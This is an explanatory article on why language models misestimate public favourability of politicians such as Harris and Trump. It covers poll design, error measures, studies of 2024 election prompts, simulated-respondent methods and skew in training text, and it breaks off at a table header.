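# Why language models mispredict public opinion about political figures

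## Favourability polls, model predictions and how the gap is measured

Large language models learn from very large collections of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Because that text includes news reports, poll results and political argument, a user can ask a model what share of the public likes a given politician, and most models will give a figure. The figures are often wrong, and for some politicians they are repeatedly wrong in the same direction. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion* (2026), Parikh, Cen and Podimata found that during the 2024 US presidential campaign, every model they could score gave the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris, a higher favourability than the polls did. Errors for her Republican opponent, Donald Trump, were smaller and varied in direction depending on the poll.

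An error is a systematic bias if it keeps the same direction when averaged over many days, questions or samples. Researchers have offered four main explanations for such bias in language models: skewed training text, answers fitted to the person asking, changes in opinion after the training data was collected, and side effects of how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

### What the polls ask, and of whom

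Favourability is the share of a population who say they have a favourable opinion of a named person. Marist Poll (2024), for example, asked Americans whether they had "a favorable or an unfavorable impression" of Harris. The standard wording in Gallup's *Favorability* series introduces the names as people in the news and lets respondents say they have never heard of someone. Favourability differs from job approval, which concerns how an office-holder is doing the job, and from voting intention, since people can vote for candidates they dislike. In ABC News' *Pennsylvania Exit Poll* for 2024, 45% of voters had a favourable opinion of Harris and 98% of those voted for her, as did 8% of the 54% with an unfavourable opinion. Together the two groups gave her about 48% of the vote, about three points more than her favourability.

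Pollsters also choose whom to count. A poll may cover all adults, registered voters only, or "likely voters", the people the pollster expects to turn out. In Marist's survey of 1–4 August 2024, Harris's favourability was 46% among adults, 47% among registered voters and 48% among those who said they would definitely vote. For JD Vance, Trump's running mate, the figures were 34%, 35% and 37%. Exit polls cover people who have just voted. The organisers match them to the actual result at the end of the night, as OPB's *What we know from the early exit polls so far* (2024) explained, so an early favourability figure can still change. On election day, Reuters published preliminary national figures of 48% favourable for Harris and 44% for Trump.

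The answer options in a poll can affect its results more than the population it samples. Two polls ran on almost the same days in mid-August 2024. AP-NORC (2024), a joint project of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,164 adults, nearly all of them online, and told them they could say they didn't know enough about a person to have an opinion. Fox News (2024) interviewed 1,105 registered voters, most of them by telephone, and offered only "never heard of" as an alternative to giving an opinion.

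| Poll, August 2024 | Population | No-opinion answer | Harris, fav./unfav. | Trump, fav./unfav. | Vance, fav./unfav. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 8–12 | Adults | Don't know enough | 48/45 | 41/56 | 27/44 |
| Fox News, 9–12 | Registered voters | Never heard of | 48/51 | 47/53 | 38/51 |
| Marist Poll, 1–4 | Adults | Unsure or never heard | 46/48 | 44/53 | 34/43 |

Vance was new to national politics, and AP-NORC's *Strong partisan differences in the public's opinion of the candidates for president* (2024) reported that close to three in ten respondents gave no opinion of him. In the Fox poll, only about one in ten gave no opinion, and his favourable and unfavourable shares were higher by 11 and 7 points. His favourability differed by only one point between adults and registered voters in the Marist data, so the answer options probably account for much of the difference between the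 AP-NORC and Fox polls. People will give an opinion of someone they don't know if the question makes it easy. Spark Advocacy's *What's in a net favourability score* (2026) reported that when the Canadian consultancy put two invented politicians on a list shown to 3,055 people, about a third expressed a view of them, and likes and dislikes were equally common.

The six-point gap for Trump needs another explanation, because only 2% of the AP-NORC sample said they didn't know enough about him. Some of it is chance, since a poll interviews only a sample. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual margin of error on a share p is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,067 people that comes to 3 points either way, and Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that about 95 out of 100 such surveys would land within 3 points of the true figure. AP-NORC's margin was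 3.8 points and Fox's was 3. The margin on the difference between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here about 4.8 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a six-point gap.

The remaining difference may be a house effect, which is a consistent difference between one pollster's results and those of other pollsters, caused by how it reaches people, words and orders the questions, and weights the answers to match the population. One pair of polls can't establish that a difference is consistent, so forecasters estimate house effects from many polls. In September 2024, *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump*, from Nate Silver's newsletter Silver Bulletin, put the house effect on Harris's lead over Trump at −2.6 points for Rasmussen Reports, +1.9 for Ipsos, and almost exactly zero for the New York Times/Siena poll. For its approval averages,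 Silver Bulletin adjusts the approving and disapproving shares separately, because some firms persistently find more undecided people than others do. Because a house effect is measured relative to other pollsters, a firm with no house effect can still be wrong if the others are wrong in the same way.

### How a model produces a figure

Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict text. Given the opening of a news story about a poll, it assigns a probability to each word or fragment that might come next. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests, largely by rewarding the kind of answer that people prefer. The training text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. Retrieval partly makes up for this by searching for or fetching documents and adding them to the prompt,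 so that a model whose training ended a year ago can use this week's polls in its answer.

In direct estimation, the user asks the model for the population figure. A prompt might read: *What percentage of US adults would say they have a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris, what percentage an unfavourable one, and what percentage would say they haven't heard enough about her? Give three numbers that add up to 100.* Parikh and colleagues used data from a prompt of this kind, which asked how voters would divide between "Favorable", "Unfavorable" and "Omit" on an exit-poll question. It may not be possible to tell from the reply whether the model has reproduced a poll from its training text or only produced plausible numbers.

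The other method uses simulated respondents. The user describes one person at a time, has the model answer as that person, and adds up the answers. A prompt might read: *You are a 61-year-old white woman with a bachelor's degree. You live in Florida, think of yourself as a moderate and belong to neither party. Is your opinion of Kamala Harris favourable or unfavourable, or haven't you heard enough about her? Reply with one of the three answers only.* The method goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2023), for which Argyle, Busby and colleagues wrote thousands of such descriptions from the records of real participants in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer for each one and called the result a silicon sample.

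The people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the country, so a model's unprompted answer may reflect the wrong mix of people. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the mix from a real survey and used the model only to predict how each kind of person would respond. The estimate is F = Σ w_g f_g, where w_g is the share of the population in group g and f_g is the share of that group the model predicts would answer "favourable". Correct weights do not fix errors in f_g, and direct estimation relies on the model for both the weights and the responses.

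Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, applied the method to 1,500 adults whom the survey company Verasight had interviewed in June 2025, describing each to the model by age, sex, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. With the best OpenAI model Morris tried, 39% of the simulated people approved of Trump's job performance, compared with 42% of the real ones. Almost none of the simulated people chose "don't know", which 3% of the real sample did. National totals like these can be more accurate than the figures for the groups within them. For example, if a model puts a politician five points too high among Democrats and five too low among Republicans, the two errors nearly cancel in the national figure. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and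 to make some answers nearly universal.

Customers want these predictions quickly and at low cost. Polling has become harder. Parikh and colleagues cite figures showing that the response rate of US telephone surveys fell from over 35% in the 1990s to 6% in 2018. In spring 2026 Silver Bulletin described a small industry of simulated samples. It included the start-ups Electric Twin and Aaru, which was recently valued at $1 billion and whose clients included the consultancy EY and McDonald's. The established research firms Ipsos and Qualtrics were also developing simulated panels. Political campaigns have begun to take an interest in focus groups of simulated voters, the subject of *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026).

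Silver Bulletin objects that none of this is polling. A poll collects new data about what people think, while a model predicts what a poll would find. If young Black men who voted for Trump change their minds, a pollster who reaches them can detect the change, but a model without fresh data on them cannot.

### Preference, estimate and forecast

A complaint that a model is biased about a politician can refer to any of three things. The first is the model's own leaning, as shown by which candidate it picks when prompted for a preference or which adjectives it attaches to each. The second is its estimate of the public's view, which can be checked against a poll. The third is its forecast of an election result, which also depends on turnout and, for a US president, on how the votes fall across the states. Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick's *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral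 Results, Part I* (2024) made such a forecast by combining a model's predictions for each state. It gave Harris 303 of the 538 electoral votes and a 95% chance of winning, but Trump won.

A model's political preferences don't show how accurately it predicts favourability. A model that picks Harris whenever a user makes it choose may still put her favourability at 47%, because its training text contains many polls with that result. A model that refuses to pick anyone may answer 50% for every politician, which was nearly right for Harris in August 2024 but far too high for Vance. Parikh and colleagues therefore describe their results as a measure of models' estimates of public opinion, and warn against treating them as evidence of the models' own politics.

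Models' favourability estimates and election forecasts also diverge, although arithmetic links them. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues asked models to predict exit-poll answers among all voters and among each candidate's voters. Many models refused to name a winner, but their answers imply one. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone votes for either Harris or Trump, and that a model estimates Harris's favourability at 95% among her voters, 5% among Trump's and 50% overall. Her share of the vote, s, must then satisfy 95s + 5(1 − s) = 50, so s is 50%. With an overall estimate of 60%, s would be about 61%. When Cen and colleagues solved equations of this kind, the implied winner varied with the exit-poll question they used. A model's favourability figures therefore cannot be used to infer its forecast,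 or the reverse.

### Measures of error

The signed error is the predicted share minus the polled share, in percentage points, so a positive value means the model overstated the politician's favourability. The mean signed error is the average over many predictions, and it measures bias because errors in opposite directions cancel. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, and it measures the typical size of a miss in either direction.

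A simple identity connects them. Write each error as the mean error b plus a deviation from it. On squaring and averaging, the cross-terms vanish, because deviations from a mean add up to zero, and what is left is

RMSE² = b² + variance,

where the variance is the average squared deviation.

In a hypothetical example, polls put a politician's favourability at 47%, and one model predicts 59, 55, 61 and 53% on four days. Its errors are +12, +8, +14 and +6 points, with a mean of +10. The squared errors average 110, of which 100 comes from bias and 10 from variance, so the RMSE is about 10.5. A second model predicts 57, 37, 59 and 39%. Its errors are +10, −10, +12 and −8, with a mean of only +1. Its squared errors average 102, with 1 from bias and 101 from variance, so its RMSE is about 10.1, nearly the same as the first model's. Averaging the four predictions brings the second model to 48%,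 close to the poll figure, but leaves the first at 57%. Averaging more of the first model's predictions would still give about the same figure.

Many reports use net favourability, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share, which can double an error. If polls find 47% favourable, 47% unfavourable and 6% without an opinion, and a model predicts 57%, 37% and 6%, the favourable share is 10 points too high but the net figure is 20 points too high. Because the three shares add up to 100%, the net error equals twice the error in the favourable share plus the error in the no-opinion share. The no-opinion error matters for little-known politicians. AP-NORC's figures for Vance were 27% favourable and 44% unfavourable, so a model that predicted 37% and 54% would be 10 points too high on both but exactly right on the net. Sampling error can double in the same way, and Pew Research Center's rule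 is that the margin of error on the difference between two candidates' shares is about twice the margin on one share.

Errors given as percentages can also be ambiguous. If a politician's favourability is 47%, a prediction that is "10% too high" could be 57% (ten percentage points higher) or 51.7% (a tenth higher). The abstract of *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion* says that models overpredicted Harris's favourability by 10–40% but doesn't specify which meaning applies. Starting from 47%, a 40% overprediction would be 87% if measured in points, or about 66% if measured as a proportion. The paper later reports two models well above 80%, so the abstract must mean points.

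### The error in the benchmark

Polls have errors too, but signed error treats the poll as the truth. The gap between a model's prediction and a poll is the model's error minus the poll's error, and a reader cannot work out either error from the gap alone.

When a poll asks about voting, the election result later shows how much of the gap came from error in the poll. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races between 1998 and 2014 with the results. The root-mean-square error on a candidate's share of the two-party vote was about 3.5 points, twice what the reported margins of error imply. It was 2.5 points for presidential races and 3.7 for Senate races. Part of the error was a bias shared by all polls of the same election, which averaged about 2 points in absolute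 value. Newer data show errors of a broadly similar size. In Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, 23% of 10,443 polls up to 2025 missed by more than the theoretical margin, when 5% should have. Doubling the reported margin is a rule of thumb for election polls and does not apply to every survey. As *Survey statistics total margin of error II* (2026) notes, a small, carefully drawn random sample can have less total error than a huge sample of volunteers, even though its stated margin is larger.

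The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, examined polls for president and other offices from the final two weeks of the last three presidential election campaigns. According to its *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), the polls missed the margin between the two parties by an average of 5.2 points in 2016, 5.3 in 2020 and 3.3 in 2024. On average, they overstated the Democrats' margin in all three years, by 3.1, 4.6 and 2.7 points. The error on one party's share is about half the error on the margin. In the 2018 and 2022 midterm elections, the average lean was under a point. National polls did well in 2016, but polls in the contested states often missed, according to AAPOR's *Polling Accuracy*.

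Elections don't measure favourability, so nobody knows whether favourability polls are off by about as much as voting polls. If they leaned Democratic as the 2024 voting polls did, a model that overstated Harris's favourability compared with the polls overstated it by a little more compared with actual public opinion.

Averaging many polls reduces sampling error and partly cancels house effects, but it does not remove the error the polls share, as Wang (2024) pointed out in *A final snapshot and House prediction*. If voting polls are any guide, that shared error is about 2 points. The benchmark should also cover the population named in the prompt. Of the five polls that Parikh and colleagues used, three covered adults, one registered voters and one likely voters, while the prompt was about people who had voted. Judging by Marist's August figures, this mismatch makes a difference of a point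 or two, which is negligible if the model's error is 30 points but substantial if it is three.

A model that put Harris's favourability at 80% in August 2024 was 32 points above AP-NORC's figure, more than polling error could plausibly explain. A model that put it at 54% was 6 points above, within twice the poll's stated margin. For Trump, the choice of poll could change even the direction of the error. A prediction of 44% was three points too high by AP-NORC's figure and three too low by Fox News's. Asking the model every day for a month would not settle whether its prediction was too high or too low, because all thirty comparisons with a given poll would contain that poll's error.

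## What comparisons with real polls have found

Parikh and colleagues ran the closest test of favourability predictions so far, comparing several months of model answers with five polls from the 2024 campaign. Other researchers have checked models against a large survey on political issues and the results of the 2024 European Parliament elections. That work includes simulated respondents as well as direct estimation, and voters outside the United States, but it doesn't cover opinions of named politicians.

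### The 2024 favourability study

The answers came from a public dataset that Cen and colleagues collected during the campaign. In each prompt, the model had to predict how "voters" would answer an exit-poll question after the election, "by assigning percentages to each possible answer". The question was "Is your opinion of Kamala Harris favorable, or unfavorable?", or the same with Donald Trump's name, and the possible answers were "Favorable", "Unfavorable" and "Omit". Other versions in the dataset began with a statement about the user, such as "I am a Democrat", or covered only one candidate's supporters. Parikh and colleagues used only the plain question about voters in general.

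Some models replied with a list, others with a paragraph or a range. A program searched each reply for the three answer labels and extracted the percentage for each. It took the midpoint of a range and rescaled the numbers if they didn't add up to 100. Models that declined to answer, or whose replies the program couldn't turn into three percentages, were listed separately. The charts for each candidate show nine model configurations. A configuration is a model with or without web search, so GPT-4o counts twice.

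For the benchmark, the researchers drew five polls at random from the archive of the Roper Center for Public Opinion Research. They matched "Omit" to the share of respondents who hadn't heard enough about the candidate or refused to answer.

| Poll, 2024 | Population | Interviews | Predictions for Harris | Predictions for Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 26–28 July | Adults | 1,025 | Too high | Too high |
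| ABC News/Ipsos, 23–27 August | Adults | 2,496 | Too high | Too high |
| Quinnipiac, 23–27 August | Likely voters | 1,611 | Too high | Too low |
| Gallup, 16–28 September | Adults | 1,023 | Too high | Too low |
| CNN, 20–23 October | Registered voters | 1,704 | Too high | Too high |

The median of the models' average predictions over the whole period was about 60% favourable for Harris, 10 to 15 points above the polling average. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well above 80%. The two configurations closest to the polls were Gemini 1.0 Pro with web search and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the OpenAI models, so newer models were not reliably better. The models also underestimated her unfavourable share.

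The error remained when Parikh and colleagues took seven-day averages and looked at the dates when each poll was in the field, so it was not confined to a few odd days. Many models gave the same figure for days at a time before changing it, so a hundred days of answers hold much less information than a hundred independent predictions would.

The models' average estimates of Trump's favourability were within about 10 points of each other, while those for Harris ranged from near the polls to above 80%. The estimates for Trump were typically 5 to 8 points lower than the Quinnipiac and Gallup results. They were higher than the results of the other three polls, by roughly 10 to 15 points for ABC News/Ipsos.

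ABC News/Ipsos and Quinnipiac interviewed people on the same five days. If the same predictions were at least 5 points below one poll and 10 above the other, the two polls must have been about 15 points apart on Trump, or more. Simple random samples of their sizes would rarely differ by more than about 3 points. One poll surveyed all adults online, and the other surveyed likely voters by telephone. A prediction exactly halfway between the two would still have missed each by 7 points or more, so no prediction could have been close to both.

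Parikh and colleagues suggest that the training text over-represents some media and online communities and contains a decade of varied coverage of Trump but much less about Harris as a candidate. They also suggest that safety training may favour answers that seem less risky, and that models may produce a plausible story instead of an accurate estimate.

### Comparison with the exit poll itself

All five benchmarks were pre-election polls, so the real exit poll is a better match for the prompt. Its final national figures were 47% favourable and 52% unfavourable for Harris, and 46% and 53% for Trump (Melamede, 2024, *More voters saw Trump as the candidate of change*). A separate survey of 5,000 people who said they had voted found almost the same result, with Harris at 47% and 52% and Trump at 47% and 53% (Bennett, 2024, *2024 Post-Election Survey*).

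The median prediction for Harris was about 13 points higher than the exit poll result, and the predictions from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were more than 33 points higher. The choice of adults or voters as the benchmark therefore can't explain most of the error.

The exit poll is less useful for judging the predictions for Trump, which were so close to the polls that a difference of a few points can change whether they look too high or too low. Of the five benchmarks, Quinnipiac's likely voters and CNN's registered voters most resemble the people named in the prompt. The models' predictions for Trump were too low compared with Quinnipiac's poll and too high compared with CNN's.

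One of the answers that Parikh and colleagues quote doesn't fit their averages. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that 42% of voters would view Harris favourably and 51% unfavourably, with 7% skipping the question. The favourable share is 18 points below the median for all models and 5 points below the exit poll. Most of the 5-point gap comes from the 7% who skipped the question, since the exit poll's favourable and unfavourable shares leave only 1% without an opinion. Among voters who gave an opinion, Claude's figures put Harris at 45% favourable, close to the exit poll's 47%. One answer can't disprove an average taken over months, but for this model's average to be above the polls, its answers on many other days must have been higher. Parikh and colleagues don't explain the difference.

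### Missing models and a sample of two

Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-4 and a plain Google search, included in the dataset for comparison, gave no usable figures for Harris. For Trump, Parikh and colleagues list the same exclusions except Claude 3 Haiku. That should leave ten configurations, but the paper charts nine. When asked about Harris, Haiku often replied that it would not speculate about hypothetical exit polls and aimed to avoid "making partisan predictions". The questions about Harris and Trump differed only in the name, so the name must have affected the response. The researchers think such refusals reflect deliberate safeguards against election misinformation. If so, the safeguard worked unevenly, and the answers alone don't show whether Anthropic, Haiku's developer, intended that.

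The finding that every model overstated Harris's favourability excludes models that refused to give a number. Models that readily give numbers may also be the overconfident ones. If Haiku, Gemini and GPT-4 had answered and all put Harris at 42%, the median of the twelve models would still have been above the polls, since the other nine were, but not every model would have overstated her favourability.

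The choice of politicians is a more serious limit. Harris and Trump differ in party, sex, race and time at the centre of national politics. Harris became a presidential candidate in late July 2024, while Trump was running for the third time. With only one politician from each party, nobody can tell which of these differences matters. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern resembles a left-leaning error, but they think the difference in the size of the errors suggests that the models had more information about one candidate than the other.

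The dataset allows a partial test that the paper doesn't report, because it includes the same question about Joe Biden, a Democrat with decades of press coverage. Models should have overstated his favourability too if party caused the error, but estimated it more accurately if the cause was thin coverage of Harris. Three politicians from one campaign would still be a small sample, and predictions in a 2026 test on Senate races erred towards Republicans.

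### The dataset and the implied winner

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for a total of 12,606 prompts. They added 32 questions from standard tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge to help detect model changes unrelated to the election. From 23 July to 12 November 2024, they put most of the prompts to 12 models nearly every day. Eight models had no web access, one from the search company Perplexity had it built in, and the researchers connected the other three to Google Search. All 12 models came out before July 2024, so the results don't describe current ones.

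The researchers queried the models through the developers' programming interfaces, not the public chatbots, whose extra instructions and safeguards can change their behavior. For the models without web access, they set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to zero. Answers still varied from day to day and sometimes shifted abruptly. GPT-4o's answers changed in early October, when OpenAI replaced the version behind that name, so an average for "GPT-4o" over the campaign mixes two versions. Another shift, on 3 September, affected several Claude and GPT models at once, and Cen and colleagues found no clear cause for it.

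The researchers used a fuller version of the two-candidate calculation shown earlier to work out which winner a model's exit-poll answers implied. For a given question, such as whether life for the next generation will be better or worse than today, each model predicted the answers of four groups: all voters, Harris voters, Trump voters and Biden voters. The researchers had kept Biden in the survey after he withdrew.

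If every voter belongs to one of the three groups, the percentage of all voters who give a particular answer must be a weighted average of the groups' percentages:

x_all = b_H x_H + b_T x_T + b_B x_B.

Here x_H is the predicted percentage of Harris voters who give that answer, and b_H is the share of the vote that the model implies for Harris. The other terms are defined likewise for Trump and Biden. The model supplies every x, and the three values of b are unknown. Each possible answer on each day gives one equation, so a question with four answers, asked daily until the election, would give more than 400 equations for the three unknowns. A program then looks for shares that fit these equations, with none below zero, and rescales them to add up to one. In a second version, the researchers used only Harris and Trump voters.

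Some sets of answers have no solution because they contradict one another. For example, GPT-4o predicted that the percentage expecting life to get better would be lower among all voters than among Harris, Trump or Biden voters, but a weighted average can't be lower than every number that goes into it. Cen and colleagues left out questions for which the program found no solution.

For the remaining questions, the implied winner depended on the subject. With Biden left out, GPT-4o's answers about issues tended to imply more Harris voters than Trump voters, while its answers about the candidates, how well the federal government works and the next generation's prospects implied more Trump voters. If a model had one settled forecast, its answers would imply about the same vote shares whatever the question. The method is therefore better evidence that a model's answers are inconsistent than that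 they reflect a hidden prediction.

The result for questions about the candidates is hard to reconcile with the favourability study. If GPT-4o put Harris's favourability at 95% among her own voters and 5% among Trump's, an overall figure of 80% would imply that she had won 83% of the vote, since (80 − 5)/90 ≈ 0.83. Yet Cen and colleagues report that GPT-4o's answers about how voters felt towards Harris implied more Trump voters. The survey had several questions about Harris, including her temperament and her work as vice president, so the favourability question may have been an exception. The two teams also extracted the percentages differently. Parikh and colleagues matched text patterns, while Cen and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o mini, to read the answers and then corrected many of its labels by hand. The dataset is publicly available, so checking GPT-4o's original replies would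 show whether it put Harris above 80%.

### The adjectives

The survey also asked which candidate was the "most" likable, competent, divisive and so on. GPT-4o mini scored each reply for how closely it matched Trump, Harris, Biden, another person or no clear answer. Cen and colleagues then compared the three candidates' scores. Trump scored high on "divisive", "corrupt", "temperamental" and "charismatic", and low on "compassionate" and "diplomatic". Harris scored high on "compassionate" and "honorable" and low on "corrupt" and "divisive". Biden scored higher than both on "collaborative", "diplomatic", "pragmatic" and "principled", even though most of the answers were collected after he withdrew.

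Harris and Trump scored about equally on "likable", "trustworthy", "competent" and "qualified". If the models' own descriptions of the candidates had driven their favourability estimates, one might expect Harris to lead clearly on likability at least. The comparison is rough because the scores average over nearly all the models and every version of the prompt, and because more than 40% of replies for each adjective named nobody or somebody other than the three.

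After Harris secured the nomination in early August, Biden's share fell on almost every adjective. Harris gained nearly all of what he lost on "likable", "popular" and "charismatic", but Trump gained most of what he lost on "competent", "decisive" and "trustworthy". Cen and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the changes to the nomination, since much else happened in the same months.

### Web search in the 2024 data

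Parikh and colleagues found that web search did not consistently improve models' predictions, even though it let the models look up current polls instead of relying on old text. Models with web search changed their answers more often, but they still overstated Harris's favourability.

This finding rests on only two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, because isolating the effect of search requires comparing the same model with and without it. Perplexity's model had no offline version in the dataset, and Gemini 1.0 Pro without search gave no usable answer about Harris. Gemini with search was one of the two most accurate configurations for Harris, but without an offline result to compare, nobody can say whether search was the reason.

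Another problem was that Cen and colleagues cut off responses after 128 tokens (words or word fragments) to save money. That is a little under 100 English words, but the instructions allowed up to 100. Models with search often began by summarising the request, and many reached the limit before answering it. The researchers warn that this made these models' responses look artificially alike. They think the cut-off explains why Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search seemed unaffected by shifts that appeared in the offline version. For GPT-4o with search, incomplete answers became more common around mid-October.

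The favourability averages exclude answers that stop before giving any percentages, so the averages for models with search come from replies that gave the numbers early, which may not be typical. Adding a Google tool to a 2024 model, under a tight word limit, did not remove the error. This result provides little evidence about current systems that can read several polls in full before answering. Researchers began testing newer models on fresh polls in autumn 2026.

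### Direct estimates on political issues

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) found that asking a model directly for percentages usually worked better than simulating respondents, so the large errors for Harris don't necessarily mean the method is bad. The paper used 84 questions on subjects such as health care, guns and abortion from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. It divided the respondents into 20 groups by race (white or non-white), gender (man or woman) and five levels of ideology, from very liberal to very conservative, which gave 1,680 sets of real answers to predict.

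GPT-4o mini simulated respondents by answering each question 20 times as a member of the group, giving a reason each time. For direct estimation, it estimated in a single reply what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The main measure of error was the earth mover's distance, which is the share of responses that would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one, multiplied by how far they would have to move along the answer scale. On a yes-or-no question, this is the difference between the predicted and real percentages of people who say yes.

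Direct estimation had the smaller error in 77% of the 1,680 cases. Its average error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 9 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The average error for simulated respondents was about 11 points higher, mainly because they were too much alike. In many cases the model gave the same answer all 20 times. If 60% of a group supports a policy and the model makes every simulated member a supporter, the prediction will be 100%. Simulated respondents did better only in some cases where the real group was nearly unanimous.

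So asking for percentages doesn't by itself produce errors of 30 points, at least for this model on issue questions. Gong and colleagues did find that direct estimates were less accurate for conservative and very conservative groups, but the difference was small. On the yes-or-no scale, the error was about 1.5 points larger than for moderates, while the error for liberal groups was close to that for moderates. Their measures ignore the direction of errors, so they don't show whether the model made conservatives sound too liberal.

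The size of the error in direct estimates was partly predictable. A statistical model that used only the question's wording, the prompt version and the group accounted for about half of the variation in error on questions it had not seen, so a pollster could have some idea in advance of which estimates to distrust. For simulated respondents, the same approach did worse than always guessing the average error. Small changes in the prompt had little effect. Reminding the language model that opinions need not be evenly spread made its average answer slightly less accurate.

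These results come from one small model and one survey. The survey data came out in March 2023, before the model's training cutoff in October 2023, so the training text may have included summaries of the survey's results. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the text included figures for groups as specific as the ones they studied. They also left out questions closely tied to political leaning, and opinions of politicians are more partisan than opinions on many issues.

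### The 2024 European Parliament elections

Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *United in Diversity?*, tested simulated respondents on an election that had not yet happened. They took 26,047 eligible voters in all 27 EU countries from a Eurobarometer survey of May and June 2023 and described each one to a model. The description gave the person's age, gender, education, work, social class and the type of area they lived in, and the full version added their interest in politics, left-right position and views on the EU. The prompt listed the main parties in the person's country and asked the model whether the person would vote, and for whom. The researchers weighted the answers to represent each country's population and compared the totals with the real results.

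With GPT-4 Turbo and the full description in English, predicted turnout averaged 83%, while actual turnout averaged 49%. The model correctly predicted the winning party in 11 of the 27 countries, and on average it put only 8% of parties in the right place in the ranking. The average error in a party's vote share was between 7 and 15 percentage points, which in many countries is as large as the share itself. For example, the German prompt named nine parties or alliances, so their average share could not have been above about 11%.

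The turnout error may have the same source as the excessive agreement that Gong and colleagues found. If the model gives the most likely answer for each person, it will predict 100% turnout among people who each have a 60% chance of voting. The predictions were closest in countries where turnout was high, and they did not reflect which countries have compulsory voting. The survey was also a year old by the election, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

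GPT-4 Turbo's predictions were more accurate for western European countries with widely used languages than for eastern ones with Slavic languages. In Germany, France, Poland, Sweden and Slovakia, von der Heyde and colleagues also tried prompts in the national language. These generally made the turnout predictions worse, except in Poland, where the predictions were already so poor that the language made no difference. For party shares, English worked better in Germany and Sweden and slightly worse in France and Poland. In either language, predictions were worse when the prompts left out political attitudes. Such attitudes have to come from a survey, which is a problem for anyone hoping to replace surveys with a model.

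The researchers ran the same test on two other models. Llama 3.1 overstated turnout by even more, though its errors on party shares were smaller. Mistral 7B couldn't do the task. It often replied that the answer was difficult to know, or wrote so much that its response was cut off.

Across Europe, errors were larger for parties that were neither green nor on the left. For Germany, LMU Munich's *Is human public opinion really “United in Diversity” in LLMs?* (2024) reported that GPT underestimated support for the far right. This resembles the overstatement of Harris's favourability, but the Europe-wide figures are absolute errors, which don't show whether predictions were too high or too low. Absolute errors also tend to be larger for bigger parties. If a model predicts half the true share for every party, it will miss a party on 30% by 15 points and a party on 6% by only 3. Conservative parties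 could therefore have larger errors without any political skew in the model, wherever they are bigger than the greens and the left.

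## The view that models repeat a skew in their training text

A language model learns about public opinion only from text, and the people who write that text are not a representative sample of voters. Many voters never publish an opinion of any politician, while journalists, campaigners and heavy users of social media publish many. Developers then choose which of that text to keep. If the remaining text praises a politician more often than voters would, a model trained on it may overstate how many people like that politician. The model can make this error even if it has learned to predict its training text correctly.

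A skew in the training text would explain why models from different companies all overstated Harris's favourability in 2024, since they train on many of the same web pages. It would also explain why the error lasted for months, because a model's training text stays the same once training ends.

Few figures exist on who writes the text that models train on. *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that 69% of Twitter users in the United States were Democrats and 26% were Republicans. Its own sample, which classified accounts by the politicians they followed, had 2.5 times as many Democratic accounts as Republican ones. The Democratic accounts had posted only 1.6 times as many usable tweets, because the average Republican account wrote more. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites research describing the editors of Wikipedia, a common source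 of training text, as mostly Western, young, white and male.

### Volume, warmth and coverage

Training text can be skewed because more of it comes from one political side, or because it describes one side's politicians more kindly, regardless of who wrote it. It can also contain little about how the public regards someone who recently became prominent.

The amount of text about a politician is a poor guide to how favorable that text is. Jiang and colleagues found the name "Pelosi" 15,844 times in tweets from Republican supporters and 5,985 times in an equal number of tweets from Democratic supporters. Yet in a national survey, Republicans gave Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, an average rating of 16 out of 100, and Democrats gave her 62. The party that mentioned a person or group more often also rated it higher for only 16 of the 30 names in the survey.

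A politician can also get a lot of coverage that includes little about their popularity. A thousand articles about a governor's budget, for example, may contain no poll about the governor.

### The political content of open training data

The companies behind the best-known models don't publish their training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines three smaller models with open data: OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. The researchers chose models whose training collections did not overlap, so that a skew in all three could not come from one shared file.

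The researchers left out code and mathematics and drew a random sample of 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main collection and 200,000 from most of the others. The exception was a set of about 255,000 documents used to teach OLMo 3 human preferences, which they processed in full. After removing non-English text, they used two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, which included everything without political content. If one model's label was neutral and the other's was not, they used the label that wasn't neutral. If one label was left and the other right, they used Gemma's.

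| Collection | Use | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
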